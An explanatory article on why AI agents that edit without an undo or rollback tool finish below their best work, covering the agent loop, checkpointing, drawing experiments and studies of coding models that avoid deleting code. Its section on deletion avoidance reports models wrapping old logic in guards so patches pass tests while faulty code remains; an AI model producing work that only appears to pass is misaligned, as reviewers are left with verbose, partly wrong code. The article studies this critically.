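# AI agents that edit their own work without an undo tool: why quality falls and what rollback changes

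## What it means for an agent to edit without undo

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. People use agents to write software, operate computer programs and occasionally draw. Most agents try to fix a mistake by making another edit on top of the last one rather than returning to an earlier version, and the version they hand in is sometimes worse than one they had already produced.

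The startup TryAI asked four commercial models to copy famous paintings with a small set of drawing tools. A reader of the experiment noticed that many of the scores gradually fell as the runs went on, and in July 2026 suggested that this happened because the models looked at the canvas only after drawing on it and had no command for restoring a previous version. The reader thought coding models behaved in much the same way, writing more code to fix problems that earlier code had created when they could have removed the broken part. Another reader wondered whether an undo tool would have improved the pictures.

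The reader's explanation was a conjecture, because TryAI didn't run the experiment with an undo tool for comparison. The reader also combined two claims that call for different remedies. The reader blamed a missing tool for the problem with the drawings, but the problem described in the code was a habit, since a coding agent can delete a line at any step.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a final answer.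 The files changed by those calls often matter more than the answer.

Each new Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. OpenAI designed it that way to save money. When the beginning matches, its servers can reuse the computation from the previous call, so the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. If the working directory changes halfway through, Codex therefore appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one. Cutting off the end of the history would still allow this reuse, because what remains is an exact prefix. The regular exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces a history that has passed a set length with a shorter list of items representing the conversation. Compaction doesn't change the files, so it doesn't undo any of the agent's edits to them.

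*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recovery system for agents, provides a compact notation for all this. At step t, the agent has a context c_t, which is everything the model reads before it chooses an action, including its own earlier actions. It also has a work state s_t, which is the canvas, files or database it is editing, along with their surroundings. One step then goes as follows.

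```
u_t ~ π(c_t)                          the model draws a decision
(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, u_t)      the tool changes the work and returns a result
c_{t+1} = U(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})        decision and result join the context
```

The model's policy π takes the context as input, not the work state, so if the context describes a file wrongly, the model acts on the wrong description until it looks at the file again. The sequence of contexts and states only grows, so a mistake at step k stays in every later context and, unless a later action removes it, in every later work state. Zhuang and colleagues point out that an agent that recognises the mistake can only append corrective actions, which may not fully reverse it. This is forward-only editing, in which every correction is a new action on the latest state and nothing restores an earlier one.

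The alternatives need a checkpoint, which is a copy of the work state, the context or both, saved at one step. A full checkpoint contains both and is written d_t = (c_t, s_t). Rollback means restoring a checkpoint and continuing from it; "undo" and "revert" are names for the same operation on one edit or one file. A restart returns to d_0, with or without notes from the failed attempt. In keep-best selection, the agent continues without going back, and the highest-scoring saved version becomes the final result. This requires an evaluator, which is whatever is used to compare versions, such as a test suite, a score, a person or a model.

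### One wrong edit and six ways to deal with it

Suppose an agent has to write a function that computes what a customer owes by adding up the prices, subtracting any discount, and adding a $5 delivery fee on orders under $50. The agent makes five one-line edits, and edit 3 is wrong because it treats the prices, which are in dollars, as cents.

```
def amount_due(prices, discount):
    total = sum(prices)                  # edit 1
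    total = total - discount             # edit 2
    total = total / 100                  # edit 3 (wrong)
    if total < 0.50: total += 0.05       # edit 4
    return round(total, 2)               # edit 5
```

Edit 3 introduced an error, and edit 4 built on it. The agent printed the running total, saw 0.40 for a $40 order, and scaled the fee and the threshold to match. Edit 5 is unrelated to the error. A test then shows that the function returns 0.45 for a $40 order that should come to $45. The last sound checkpoint is s_2, the file as it stood after edit 2.

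| What happens next | The file afterwards | The context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Corrective patch: the agent inserts `total = total * 100` above the last line | All five edits and a sixth; passes the test | The whole history, mistake included, plus the patch |
| (b) Manual deletion: the agent removes the line from edit 3 | Edits 1, 2, 4 and 5; returns 40 and fails the test | The whole history, mistake included, plus the deletion |
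| (c) Rollback of the file alone, to s_2 | Edits 1 and 2 | The whole history, including three edits that the file no longer contains |
| (d) Rollback of file and context, to d_2 | Edits 1 and 2 | The history up to edit 2, with no trace of the mistake unless someone adds a note |
| (e) Restart, from d_0 | The bare function header | The original request, with or without notes |
| (f) Keep-best selection | Whichever saved version scored highest | The whole history |

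The patch is the typical forward-only repair, and it makes the function give the right amount for every order. But the file now divides by 100 and multiplies by 100 for no reason, and anyone who later raises the delivery fee to $6 has to know to write 0.06. Deleting edit 3 by hand produces tidier code but a wrong answer. The agent had fitted edit 4 to edit 3, so with the division gone, almost every order ships free. The deletion doesn't restore an earlier version of the file, because edits 1, 2, 4 and 5 had never existed together without edit 3, and the agent still has to find and repair edit 4.

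Rolling back only the file removes edits 3 and 4, but it also removes edit 5, which was fine, and leaves the agent with a false record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers this operation. Its guide, *File checkpointing*, says that rewinding restores the files on disk but leaves the conversation history and context intact. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that keeping a history of effects that no longer exist can mislead the agent, but discarding it loses the evidence of what failed. In the example, an agent that relied on its record would count edit 5 as done and might hand in a function that returns nothing.

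Rolling back both halves removes the contradiction, but the model then draws its next decision from π(c_2), the same distribution that produced edit 3, so it is as likely to make the same mistake as it was the first time. A model that always picks its most probable output would make the same edit again. Zhuang and colleagues therefore have the agent write a short "rewind memory" of the failed attempt, which their system adds to the restored context. A restart also needs such notes, and it loses edits 1 and 2 as well. That loss is small in a five-line function but would be large after several hundred steps.

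Keep-best selection cannot help at this point, because it can return only one of the versions so far, and all of them, from s_0 to s_5, fail the test. If the agent had patched the file, passed the test and then broken the function while tidying up, selection would have returned the patched version.

### An eraser is not an undo command

The July conjecture did not distinguish among an agent's ability to remove material, its ability to restore an exact earlier state, and its inclination to do either.

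IBM Think's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that TryAI's models could pick a colour, set the pressure, lay down strokes, smudge and erase, yet all eight scored runs ended below their mid-run peaks. The lack of an eraser therefore cannot explain the decline, but the lack of an undo command still might, because erasing a bad stroke leaves a gap where the earlier paint was, much as deleting edit 3 left edit 4 stranded.

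In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use a stricter definition, under which an action is reversible if a later action can return the world to exactly the state it was in before. They note that an agent's context can always be restored exactly, since the harness can cut it back to any earlier length. Only part of the work state can be restored exactly.

Coding agents can easily delete text but may lack a command to undo an edit. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the reference page for the editor that developers can give to Claude models, lists commands to view a file, create one, insert text and replace one string with another. An agent can delete a string by replacing it with nothing. An earlier edition of the page also documented `undo_edit`, which reverted the last edit to a file. Anthropic dropped that command from the version of the editor it released for Claude 4 in April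 2025, and gave no reason in the change log.

A model without an undo tool can still usually reverse a recent replacement, because the old and new text both remain in its context and it can send the request again with the two strings swapped. If it has access to a command line and a version-control program such as Git, it can also restore any committed version. However, Guo and colleagues observe that rebuilding a state by hand takes extra tool calls and is impossible if the data is gone.

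Often a restore function exists, but someone other than the agent controls it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the state of the code before each user prompt. Its documentation describes a rewind menu that the user can open to restore the code, the conversation or both. The snapshots miss changes that the agent makes through shell commands. Guo and colleagues compared nine earlier systems for saving and recovering an agent's state. Seven gave the agent no way to start a recovery, one gave it partial control, and one gave it full control.

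An agent that is given a rollback tool may not use it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to read a spreadsheet on a machine that lacked the necessary programs. The agent never asked for a rollback. It kept trying different approaches, at one point repeating a command and getting an identical result, until a separate reviewing component returned it to the point where the problem had first appeared. The failed commands had not damaged anything, so the rollback had no work to restore, but it did remove the failed attempts from the agent's context. A single run is not enough to establish how common this behavior is.

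### Three candidate causes

The decline might come from deletion avoidance, which is models' tendency to keep code that the intended change requires removing. An agent with this tendency would choose the patch in the example even though it could delete instead. If this is the main cause, leftover material should build up even in the work of agents that have the tools to remove it, and agents probably wouldn't use a new undo command either.

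Errors may also lead to further errors. In the example, this happened through the work itself, when the agent made a reasonable edit to fit a broken line. It can also happen through the context, because the model reads its own mistakes before every new choice. When a model makes errors at a higher rate because its context contains its own earlier errors, the effect is called self-conditioning. Researchers can separate the two routes by restoring only the files or only the context from a checkpoint. Restoring only the files should repair most of the harm if it lies there, but the agent will keep making mistakes if the harm lies in the context.

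The final version may also be worse than an earlier one simply because nothing restores or selects the better versions, even if the later edits are no worse than the earlier ones. When quality goes up and down between versions, the last will usually fall short of the best. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *RSIBench-Data*. Their agents made repeated attempts to devise training data for another language model. Each attempt trained afresh from the same base model, so a bad attempt did not affect the model used for the next one. Even so, of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78.26% ended on a lower-scoring attempt, and the rest only matched their best.

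Part of that figure follows from arithmetic, because a search that continues past its best score cannot end above it, and if five different scores arrive in random order, the best comes last only one time in five. The late failures also may not have lowered these agents' final scores, because the benchmark let each agent choose which attempt to submit.

Keep-best selection returns the best version an agent produced instead of the last one. If the evaluator is sound, this removes the quality gap between the two versions whatever caused it, so its success cannot identify the cause. A more informative test is to return the agent to its best version, let it continue editing, and see whether it improves on that version.

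## Drawing agents that finish below their own best

The pencil drawings of July 2026 come with a record of how good each copy was at several points, which most agent runs lack. The record shows that the models kept drawing after reaching their best versions. It is much weaker evidence of why the drawings then got worse. An earlier test, in which models redrew a pelican on a bicycle, suggests that the lack of an undo tool is at most part of the cause.

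### Pencils, an eraser and a blank page

TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026) covers 28 drawings by four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model copied the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's Starry Night, and drew five pictures from written prompts, such as one for a tabby cat asleep on a windowsill in the afternoon sun. Only the eight copies were scored, because the other twenty had no original to compare them with.

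Each model began with a white canvas. It chose a colour, a tip width and a pressure, then sent a batch of strokes, lines, outlines or dots in a single call. It couldn't fill a shape with solid colour, so it had to build up tone in layers, as with a real pencil. It could smudge a rectangular area to soften it, erase an area back to white, or clear the whole page. It could also look at the target at any time and use a `plan` tool to write notes between steps.

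Each time the model called `view_canvas` to see its work, the harness scored that version. The peak in each run is therefore the best version the model viewed. The model could have drawn a better one and changed it before viewing the canvas again.

TryAI's list of tools contains no undo or revert command. The only complete canvas a model could restore in one call was the blank one, and clearing the page would have left the model's context unchanged. If its earlier drawing calls were still in its context, a model could have rolled back the drawing by hand by clearing the page and resending those calls up to the version it preferred. This would have been slow, since the model would have had to redraw the picture.

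### A quarter of the score lost, or nothing gained

All eight copies finished below their peaks, but the two runs with the most detailed published accounts went wrong in different ways. IBM Think reports that Gemini looked at its Mona Lisa 22 times, reached its best score at about the fifth look, and made the copy worse over the remaining 17. Performance Golf's *Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026), a machine-written summary of the experiment, puts the peak at 0.449 and the final score at 0.337, a loss of a quarter. Claude looked at its Mona Lisa 27 times, but its score barely changed after the fifth.

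Claude's seven drawings still cost $160.58, about twenty times the $7.74 that Performance Golf gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. TryAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's drawings the best of the four and Claude's the second best. Grok made 1,349 tool calls across its runs, but 65% of them only adjusted its settings. A high number of steps therefore did not mean that a model had drawn a lot or drawn well.

TryAI concluded that the models "kept editing past their own best performance." That describes the runs accurately, but a run can easily finish below its peak even if its edits do no harm on average. Suppose each round of edits changed the score by a random amount drawn from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. In a run of n rounds, the last score would be the highest with probability C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, or about 12% for the 21 rounds between Gemini's first look and its last. If all eight runs had been that long,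 the chance that every one finished below its peak would have been about 35%.

The eight runs that finished below their best count against the idea that looking again steadily improves a drawing, since most runs would then have ended at or near their best. But they don't establish that later edits tend to make drawings worse. Gemini's loss of a quarter is stronger evidence than the count, but it comes from one run, and TryAI made only one drawing for each combination of model and task. The company itself warned that these were not objective tests of what the models can do, and it runs such tasks partly for fun.

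### What the score measures

The score was structural similarity, usually shortened to SSIM, which is a standard way of comparing two images. The calculation moves a small window across both images and compares the brightness, the contrast, and the pattern of light and dark inside it. For a window x in the painting and the matching window y in the drawing, the usual formula is:

```
             (2·μx·μy + C1) · (2·σxy + C2)
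SSIM(x,y) = ---------------------------------------
            (μx² + μy² + C1) · (σx² + σy² + C2)
```

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in a window. The covariance σxy is positive when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. C1 and C2 are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The score for the whole picture is the average over all the windows. Identical images score 1, and a window can score below zero if the drawing is light where the painting is dark and vice versa.

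This formula penalizes pencil marks heavily. Suppose a patch of dark, nearly even background in a painting has an average brightness of 60 and a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the scores for three things a model might have there, assuming that any strokes are unrelated to the faint variation in the original.

| What is on the canvas | Average brightness | Standard deviation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
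| An even layer of the right tone | 60 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Visible strokes that average out to the right tone | 60 | 20 | 0.13 |
| White paper, after erasing | 255 | 0 | 0.42 |

Most people would probably accept the strokes as a pencil shadow and see the white patch as a hole in the picture, yet the patch scores about three times as high. The models had no solid fills, so further shading could easily add this kind of texture. A model could have lowered its score by adding detail to the background of the Mona Lisa, even if a person would have preferred the result. This would also fit an early peak, because a rough block-in of the main tones can score well before it looks like a good copy. How much of the decline this explains depends on the size of the window and the resolution of the images. The simplest check would be to show people Gemini's fifth canvas and its last one, unlabeled, and ask them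 to choose the better copy.

The score and the human verdict may have differed in one case. According to Performance Golf, Gemini had the highest peak score on the Mona Lisa, but it was not among TryAI's top two. The comparison is rough because the peak score is for an unfinished copy of one painting, while the ranking covers finished work on seven tasks.

It also matters whether the models knew their scores. One reader of the experiment believed the prompt had asked them to raise the score, and another believed the harness reported it to them. In describing `view_canvas`, TryAI says only that the model sees the page and that scoring happens then. If Gemini did receive the scores, it kept drawing through a decline it could have noticed, and a way to restore the fifth canvas might have been what it needed. If it didn't, it was trying to improve the likeness as it saw it, and the score may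 have fallen partly because Gemini's aim differed from what the score measured.

### Pelicans that gained detail

Eight months earlier, Glaser (2025) ran a drawing test in which the models had much better ways to return to earlier versions. *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* adapts a popular informal benchmark that asks a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a type of image written as text. The model usually gets one attempt. Glaser instead told the models to convert the SVG to an ordinary picture, look at it, improve the SVG, and continue until they were satisfied. He gave no advice on what to improve because he wanted to see what they would choose to fix. All the models used the same browser tool to produce the picture, so that differences in rendering wouldn't affect the results.

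Glaser tested seven models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and they stopped after three to six versions. Claude Opus 4.1 made some real repairs. It added a chain from the pedals to the rear wheel and gave the pelican arms that reached the handlebars. It also added an unrequested plate of fish. GPT-5.1 at low effort put a glow around the sun and left the bicycle broken. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted for programming, started with what Glaser described as a layer cake of pelican parts and added more layers in later versions.

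Most of the models kept the composition of their first attempt and worked on the details. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro changed both the pelican's pose and the direction of the bicycle. Simon Willison (2025), who devised the original benchmark, wrote in a post with the same title that he had tried something similar a few months before and was surprised by how little the drawings improved. He thought Opus's result was the most interesting of Glaser's set, although a new red line on the bird's head made it look a bit more like a chicken.

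Glaser compared each model's first version with its last and did not score the ones in between, so the pelicans can't show a decline from a peak. They are still useful because the models had ways to undo their changes and mostly didn't use them. Each shape in an SVG is a separate piece of text, so removing a badly drawn wing leaves the shapes underneath it intact, whereas the pencil eraser turned everything in the area back to white. The models also had a command line and a file system, so they could have copied the SVG before each change and gone back to any copy. They had pictures of their earlier versions to compare because the prompt included an instruction to keep one from every round.

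GPT-5-Codex could therefore have deleted its extra layers or started again with a different design, but it did neither. One drawing from each model is weak evidence of a general tendency. But the layers were easy to remove, so a missing tool doesn't explain well why the model kept them. This looks more like the habit some coding models have of keeping lines they should delete.

### Would Gemini have pressed undo?

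Restoring its fifth canvas would have been useful to Gemini only if it had judged that canvas better than the current one. Glaser concluded from the pelicans that evaluating and improving a drawing is a different skill from producing one at the first attempt, and that seeing the picture is not enough. GPT-5-Codex seemed to treat greater complexity as improvement. A model with that preference would not use an undo command, or might use it to discard a simpler and better version.

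An experimenter could test for weak judgement simply by showing the model its best and final canvases in random order, next to the painting, and asking which copy is closer. If the model chose correctly only half the time, giving it control over undo would be pointless, although the harness could still choose for it.

Poor control of the pencil could produce the same rise and fall. On a white page, nearly any mark of roughly the right colour brings the copy closer to the painting, but once the main areas are in place, only accurate marks do. A model whose accuracy stayed the same throughout would therefore improve the copy quickly at first, then reach a point where its typical edit made it worse. It might correctly identify that the mouth was too low but be unable to move it with strokes specified by coordinates and a smudge tool that worked on rectangles. Undo would let such a model cancel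 each failed repair and finish with its best picture, but it would not make the next repair more likely to succeed.

In other drawing tests, models have also identified faults and then failed to fix them. In one hobbyist's trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified most of the problems in a pelican it had drawn with a script and suggested a different camera position, but its revised script left the camera exactly where it was. Undo would not have helped, because the model hadn't made the change it had suggested.

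A still simpler explanation is that the models stopped too late. Even without an undo tool, Gemini would have submitted its best Mona Lisa if it had stopped after the fifth look. Claude would have lost almost nothing by stopping then, and would have avoided 22 further reviews. Glaser's models chose when to finish, and he remarked that none of them knew when to quit, even though they took far fewer rounds than the pencil models. Prompting a model to look for improvements may contribute to the problem, because it can always find something to change in an imperfect picture, whether or not it can make the picture better.

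A stopping rule has to predict whether further edits will help. At its fifth look, Gemini could not have predicted that the next 17 would go badly, and a rule that stopped every run there would also stop runs that were about to improve. A restore command removes the need for prediction, because the model can try a risky repair, look at the result and discard it if it failed. This is the best argument for the undo conjecture, and it applies especially well to the pencil drawings, where a model had to choose between leaving a mistake, covering it with more marks and drawing the area again from white paper.

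### A comparison that could settle it

TryAI released its harness as open source, so other people can add a restore command and run the drawings again. Some drawing tools for models already include undo. For example, the set described on Playbooks' *Paint MCP server* page has an `undo` command that reverses the most recent operation. Reversing one operation would have helped Gemini little at its last look. A fairer test of the conjecture would let the model restore any canvas it had already viewed.

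A restore command lets the model return to an earlier version, but it also shows the model that earlier versions exist and may prompt it to compare them. Comparing only the old and new harnesses would not separate these effects, so the experiment also needs intermediate versions of the harness.

| Version of the harness | What a better finish than in the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original tools | No comparison; this is the baseline |
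| The same tools, and the model can look at any earlier canvas | The models had lost track of how good their earlier work was |
| The model can also restore any earlier canvas | The models needed a way back |
| The harness restores the previous canvas whenever an edit lowers the score | The models had a way back but used it badly |

Every version should begin from the same saved canvas, such as Gemini's fifth, with the same history in the context. Otherwise, a lucky start could decide the outcome. The experimenters should keep the model, the prompt and the target the same, and either always show the model its score or never show it. A restore should change only the canvas, since removing the failed attempts from the context as well would be a second change. Every run should have the same limit on looks and tool calls, and restores should count toward it. If the models with undo could finish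 sooner than the others, they might do better only because they stopped before their drawings got worse.

The comparison should be based on the quality of the final picture rather than the gap between the final picture and the peak, because an undo tool could close that gap by making a model so cautious that it never reaches as high a peak. The pictures should be judged by SSIM and also by people who don't know which harness produced which picture. The human judgments are essential for the last version in the table, because its harness uses SSIM to choose what to keep and is bound to do well by that measure.

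Eight pairs of runs, one for each model and painting, would be the minimum. If undo made no difference, the version with undo would still win at least six of the eight about one time in seven, and all eight one time in 256. Unless it won all eight, each model would therefore need several runs on each painting.

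## Why models add code instead of deleting it

GPT-5-Codex kept the surplus layers of its pelican drawing even though it could have deleted the text that produced them. This habit is easier to see in bug repairs than in drawings, because a human developer has often already fixed the same bug and researchers can compare the two repairs line by line.

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) call this habit "deletion avoidance" in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*. The term describes what appears in a model's patches, not anything the model may intend. In their opening example, a developer fixed a bug by removing an obsolete assignment. A model given the same bug report moved the assignment into the `else` branch of a new condition. Both patches passed the same tests.

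An invented function shows how this can happen. Suppose someone complains that a website displays "Vincent van Gogh" as "Vincent Van Gogh".

```
# Original
def display_name(user):
    name = user.full_name
    name = name.title()          # capitalizes every word
    return name

# The developer's repair
def display_name(user):
    name = user.full_name
    return name

# The model's repair
def display_name(user):
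    name = user.full_name
    if " van " in name:
        pass
    else:
        name = name.title()
    return name
```

Both repairs pass a test that checks only Van Gogh's name. But the model's version still changes "Leonardo da Vinci" to "Leonardo Da Vinci", and the next programmer who reads it has to work out why the function treats Dutch names differently.

### Reaching the function but not the line

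To find out how common such repairs are, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared developers' patches with those of five models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The models all ran in the same harness, and a patch succeeds if it passes the tests for its task. In 377 of the tasks, the developer had removed at least one line of ordinary code without putting it back nearby. The main comparison covers the 197 of these tasks that all five models solved.

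The main measure is deletion recall. If G is the set of lines the developer deleted and M is the set the model deleted, then:

```
recall = |G ∩ M| / |G|
```

Average recall on the solved tasks ran from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models usually found the right part of the program. They edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines that developers deleted, and the correct function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%. But they deleted only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines themselves. These percentages are lower than average recall because they weight every line equally, so long deletions count for more, while average recall weights every task equally.

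Recall varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Median recall was 100% for all five models, so on at least half of the solved tasks each model deleted every line the developer had deleted. On the worst quarter of solved tasks, the models deleted at most 20% to 39% of those lines, depending on the model.

A model can have low recall without deleting too little. A line that the developer rewrote counts as a deletion, so a model that fixed the bug by changing the line below it would score zero. On the solved tasks, 66% to 74% of the lines the models deleted were ones the developer had also deleted, which is close to the recall figures. If this share equaled recall within a task, the model would have deleted exactly as many lines as the developer, though some would be different lines. Averages over many tasks are only a rough guide to this, but they suggest that the models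 often delete different lines rather than fewer.

The code that models wrote instead of deleting is stronger evidence of a habit. Ebrahimi and colleagues had another language model sort the patches by strategy and support each label with lines from the patches. Of 1,703 passing patches, 29.0% kept the logic that the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it, a strategy the researchers call Guard-and-Go. In its most common form, the new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input, as in the Van Gogh example. These patches were larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases, but the models differed widely, with 97.8% for GLM-4.6 and 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

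Guard-and-Go patches can pass because tests often don't check whether the old code is gone. Ebrahimi and colleagues added such a check to 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of their 136 attempts, but passed both the tests and the new check in 41.9%. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests still contained the code that the developer had removed.

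The researchers' choice of tasks favored a large drop. They picked tasks that required many deletions and left out those where an existing test already covered the main deletion. The new check also examines the program's text without running it, so it would reject a correct repair that kept the line. The result shows how often models leave old code in place when no test requires its removal, but not how many of their repairs were wrong.

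Leftover code can matter even when a program works. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a review in which the maintainers of three projects examined 296 agent patches that had passed their tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and their complaints included verbosity.

### When deletion is the whole job

A typical SWE-bench task doesn't include an instruction to delete code. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 real edits in which the developer removed lines from a Python or JavaScript file and added none. The model receives the complete file and a short request, and must return the file with the right code deleted, not just commented out, and everything else unchanged.

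The cases are the hardest from tens of thousands of candidates. The median file has 1,551 lines, and the model has to remove 34 of them from four separate places. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the twelve models, with 79.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 74.0%. The lowest score was 18.0%.

Across all the models, 69.8% of failures left some of the unwanted code behind. The mix of mistakes changed as models improved. GPT-4.1 left code behind in 114 tasks, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 20. But the number of tasks in which the model removed all the unwanted code and made some other invalid change rose from 14 with GPT-4.1 to 32 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

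Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five of the models progressively more help. The second prompt required complete removal and ruled out guards, fallbacks and other workarounds. The third also named the relevant functions or regions, and the fourth gave the exact lines, with an instruction to change nothing else. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. The Claude figures cover the 173 tasks for which it gave a usable answer to all four prompts.

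| Model | Plain request | No workarounds | Regions named | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

A prompt that ruled out workarounds barely changed the results. It should have helped much more if a preference for adding code had caused most of the failures. Every model improved when the prompt gave the exact lines to remove, and four of the five then left code behind in 3% of tasks or fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol improved the least because leftover code had not been its main problem. It removed the right code but also made another invalid change in 16.0% of tasks with the plain request and 16.5% with the exact lines.

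CanItDelete therefore mostly tests whether a model can find every piece of a long deletion and tell where each one ends. Its requests already ask for the deletion, whereas the Van Gogh bug required the model to think of deletion without being told. The prompts were tested only on CanItDelete, so the results don't show whether a reminder to consider deletion would help with an ordinary bug report.

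### Undertrained rather than missing

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models can delete code but lack control over deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.7% when given the exact lines, which supports this conclusion, at least for the strongest model. They suspect that training gives models too little reason to delete. Training text favors addition, and a model that learns from test results can be rewarded for a patch that leaves the old code in place.

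The researchers tested this idea by training two versions of a small model with 7 billion parameters, one on an ordinary collection of programming examples and the other on the same collection plus 12,821 examples of deletion, which made up about 0.7% of the training text. With the deletion examples, the share of CanItDelete tasks in which the model left code behind fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. Its success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.4% to 30.7%.

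If such a small addition can change the behavior, lack of practice is a plausible cause, which is why the researchers call deletion undertrained rather than missing. But the trained model still failed 86% of the deletion tasks. Although it left unwanted code behind less often, only about half of that improvement came from correct edits. In the other half, the model removed all the unwanted code but made some other invalid change.

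The gain on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because 2,821 of the added examples were multi-file repairs produced by an agent running another model. Training on such repairs might have helped even if they had involved no deletion. A third version of the model, trained on the same number of ordinary repairs, would have separated the effect of deletion from the effect of practice with repairs. The experiment also covered only one model, and the researchers did not report how much its scores varied between runs.

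### People also think of adding first

People also favor adding, which is one reason to suspect the training text. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments in which participants tended to look for things to add and so missed improvements that involved removing something. The tasks included stabilizing Lego structures, improving a miniature golf course and revising summaries. Many participants added parts even when removing one would have been simpler.

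Adams and colleagues attribute people's tendency to add to how they search for ideas. People can't consider every possible change, so they think of a few promising ones and may settle on an addition before any removal occurs to them. On this account, people often overlook removals rather than dislike them. Participants missed useful removals more often when nothing in the task prompted them to subtract, when they had only one chance to notice the drawbacks of adding, and when they had more on their minds. A bug report that never mentions deletion similarly gives a model no cue to remove code.

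In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave language models similar puzzles. In one, the model had to make a five-brick Lego tower and a four-brick one the same height. Adding a brick and removing a brick are equally good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added one in all 1,000 trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. In another task, the models had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. All three models chose "abba" over "bb" almost every time, even though the researchers varied whether "add" or "remove" came first in the instructions.

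Asking a model the same question a thousand times can show that it strongly favors a particular answer, but not that it favors addition in general. The results also varied with the task. In the task closest to an agent revising its own work, the models had to improve their own summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its summary 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59% of the time. Only Mistral 7B usually made its summary longer.

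The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved code. The experiments make it plausible that models learn a human habit from human writing, but they don't show that this habit produces Guard-and-Go patches.

### Where the unneeded code comes from

The code that developers deleted in the SWE-bench tasks was already in the project when the models started. The reader who proposed the undo conjecture complained instead that models write new code to fix problems their own earlier code caused. If this happens often, finished patches should contain code left over from failed attempts.

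In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft looked for such remains in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks. They replayed each run, divided the final patch into blocks of changed lines, and traced each block to the last step that had altered it. Then they removed one block at a time and reran the tests, counting a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

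On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the surplus was new tests and documentation, and outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about even.

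The average of about 11% understates the unneeded code in both groups' patches, because a patch with a single block of code automatically counts as 100% needed. Half of the developers' patches had only one block. Across all patches, about 26% of the agents' code blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

Much of that code may have been useful in ways the tests didn't cover, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write extra inputs to check whether removing a block changed the program's behavior. The comparison with developers then depended on which changes in behavior counted as useful.

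| A code block is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| the tests fail without it, or removing it moves the program's behavior away from the developer's version | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| the tests fail without it, or removing it changes the program's behavior at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents were about as economical as developers by the first and third standards, and somewhat less so by the second. The second standard favors developers because it compares their patches with themselves, and the third counts even unwanted behavior as useful.

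The origin of the unneeded code is more relevant to the undo conjecture. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, only 154 came from debugging steps, in which the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. The agent wrote 83% of the blocks while writing its intended solution and 11% while later revising it. Code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first solution (29% versus 25%).

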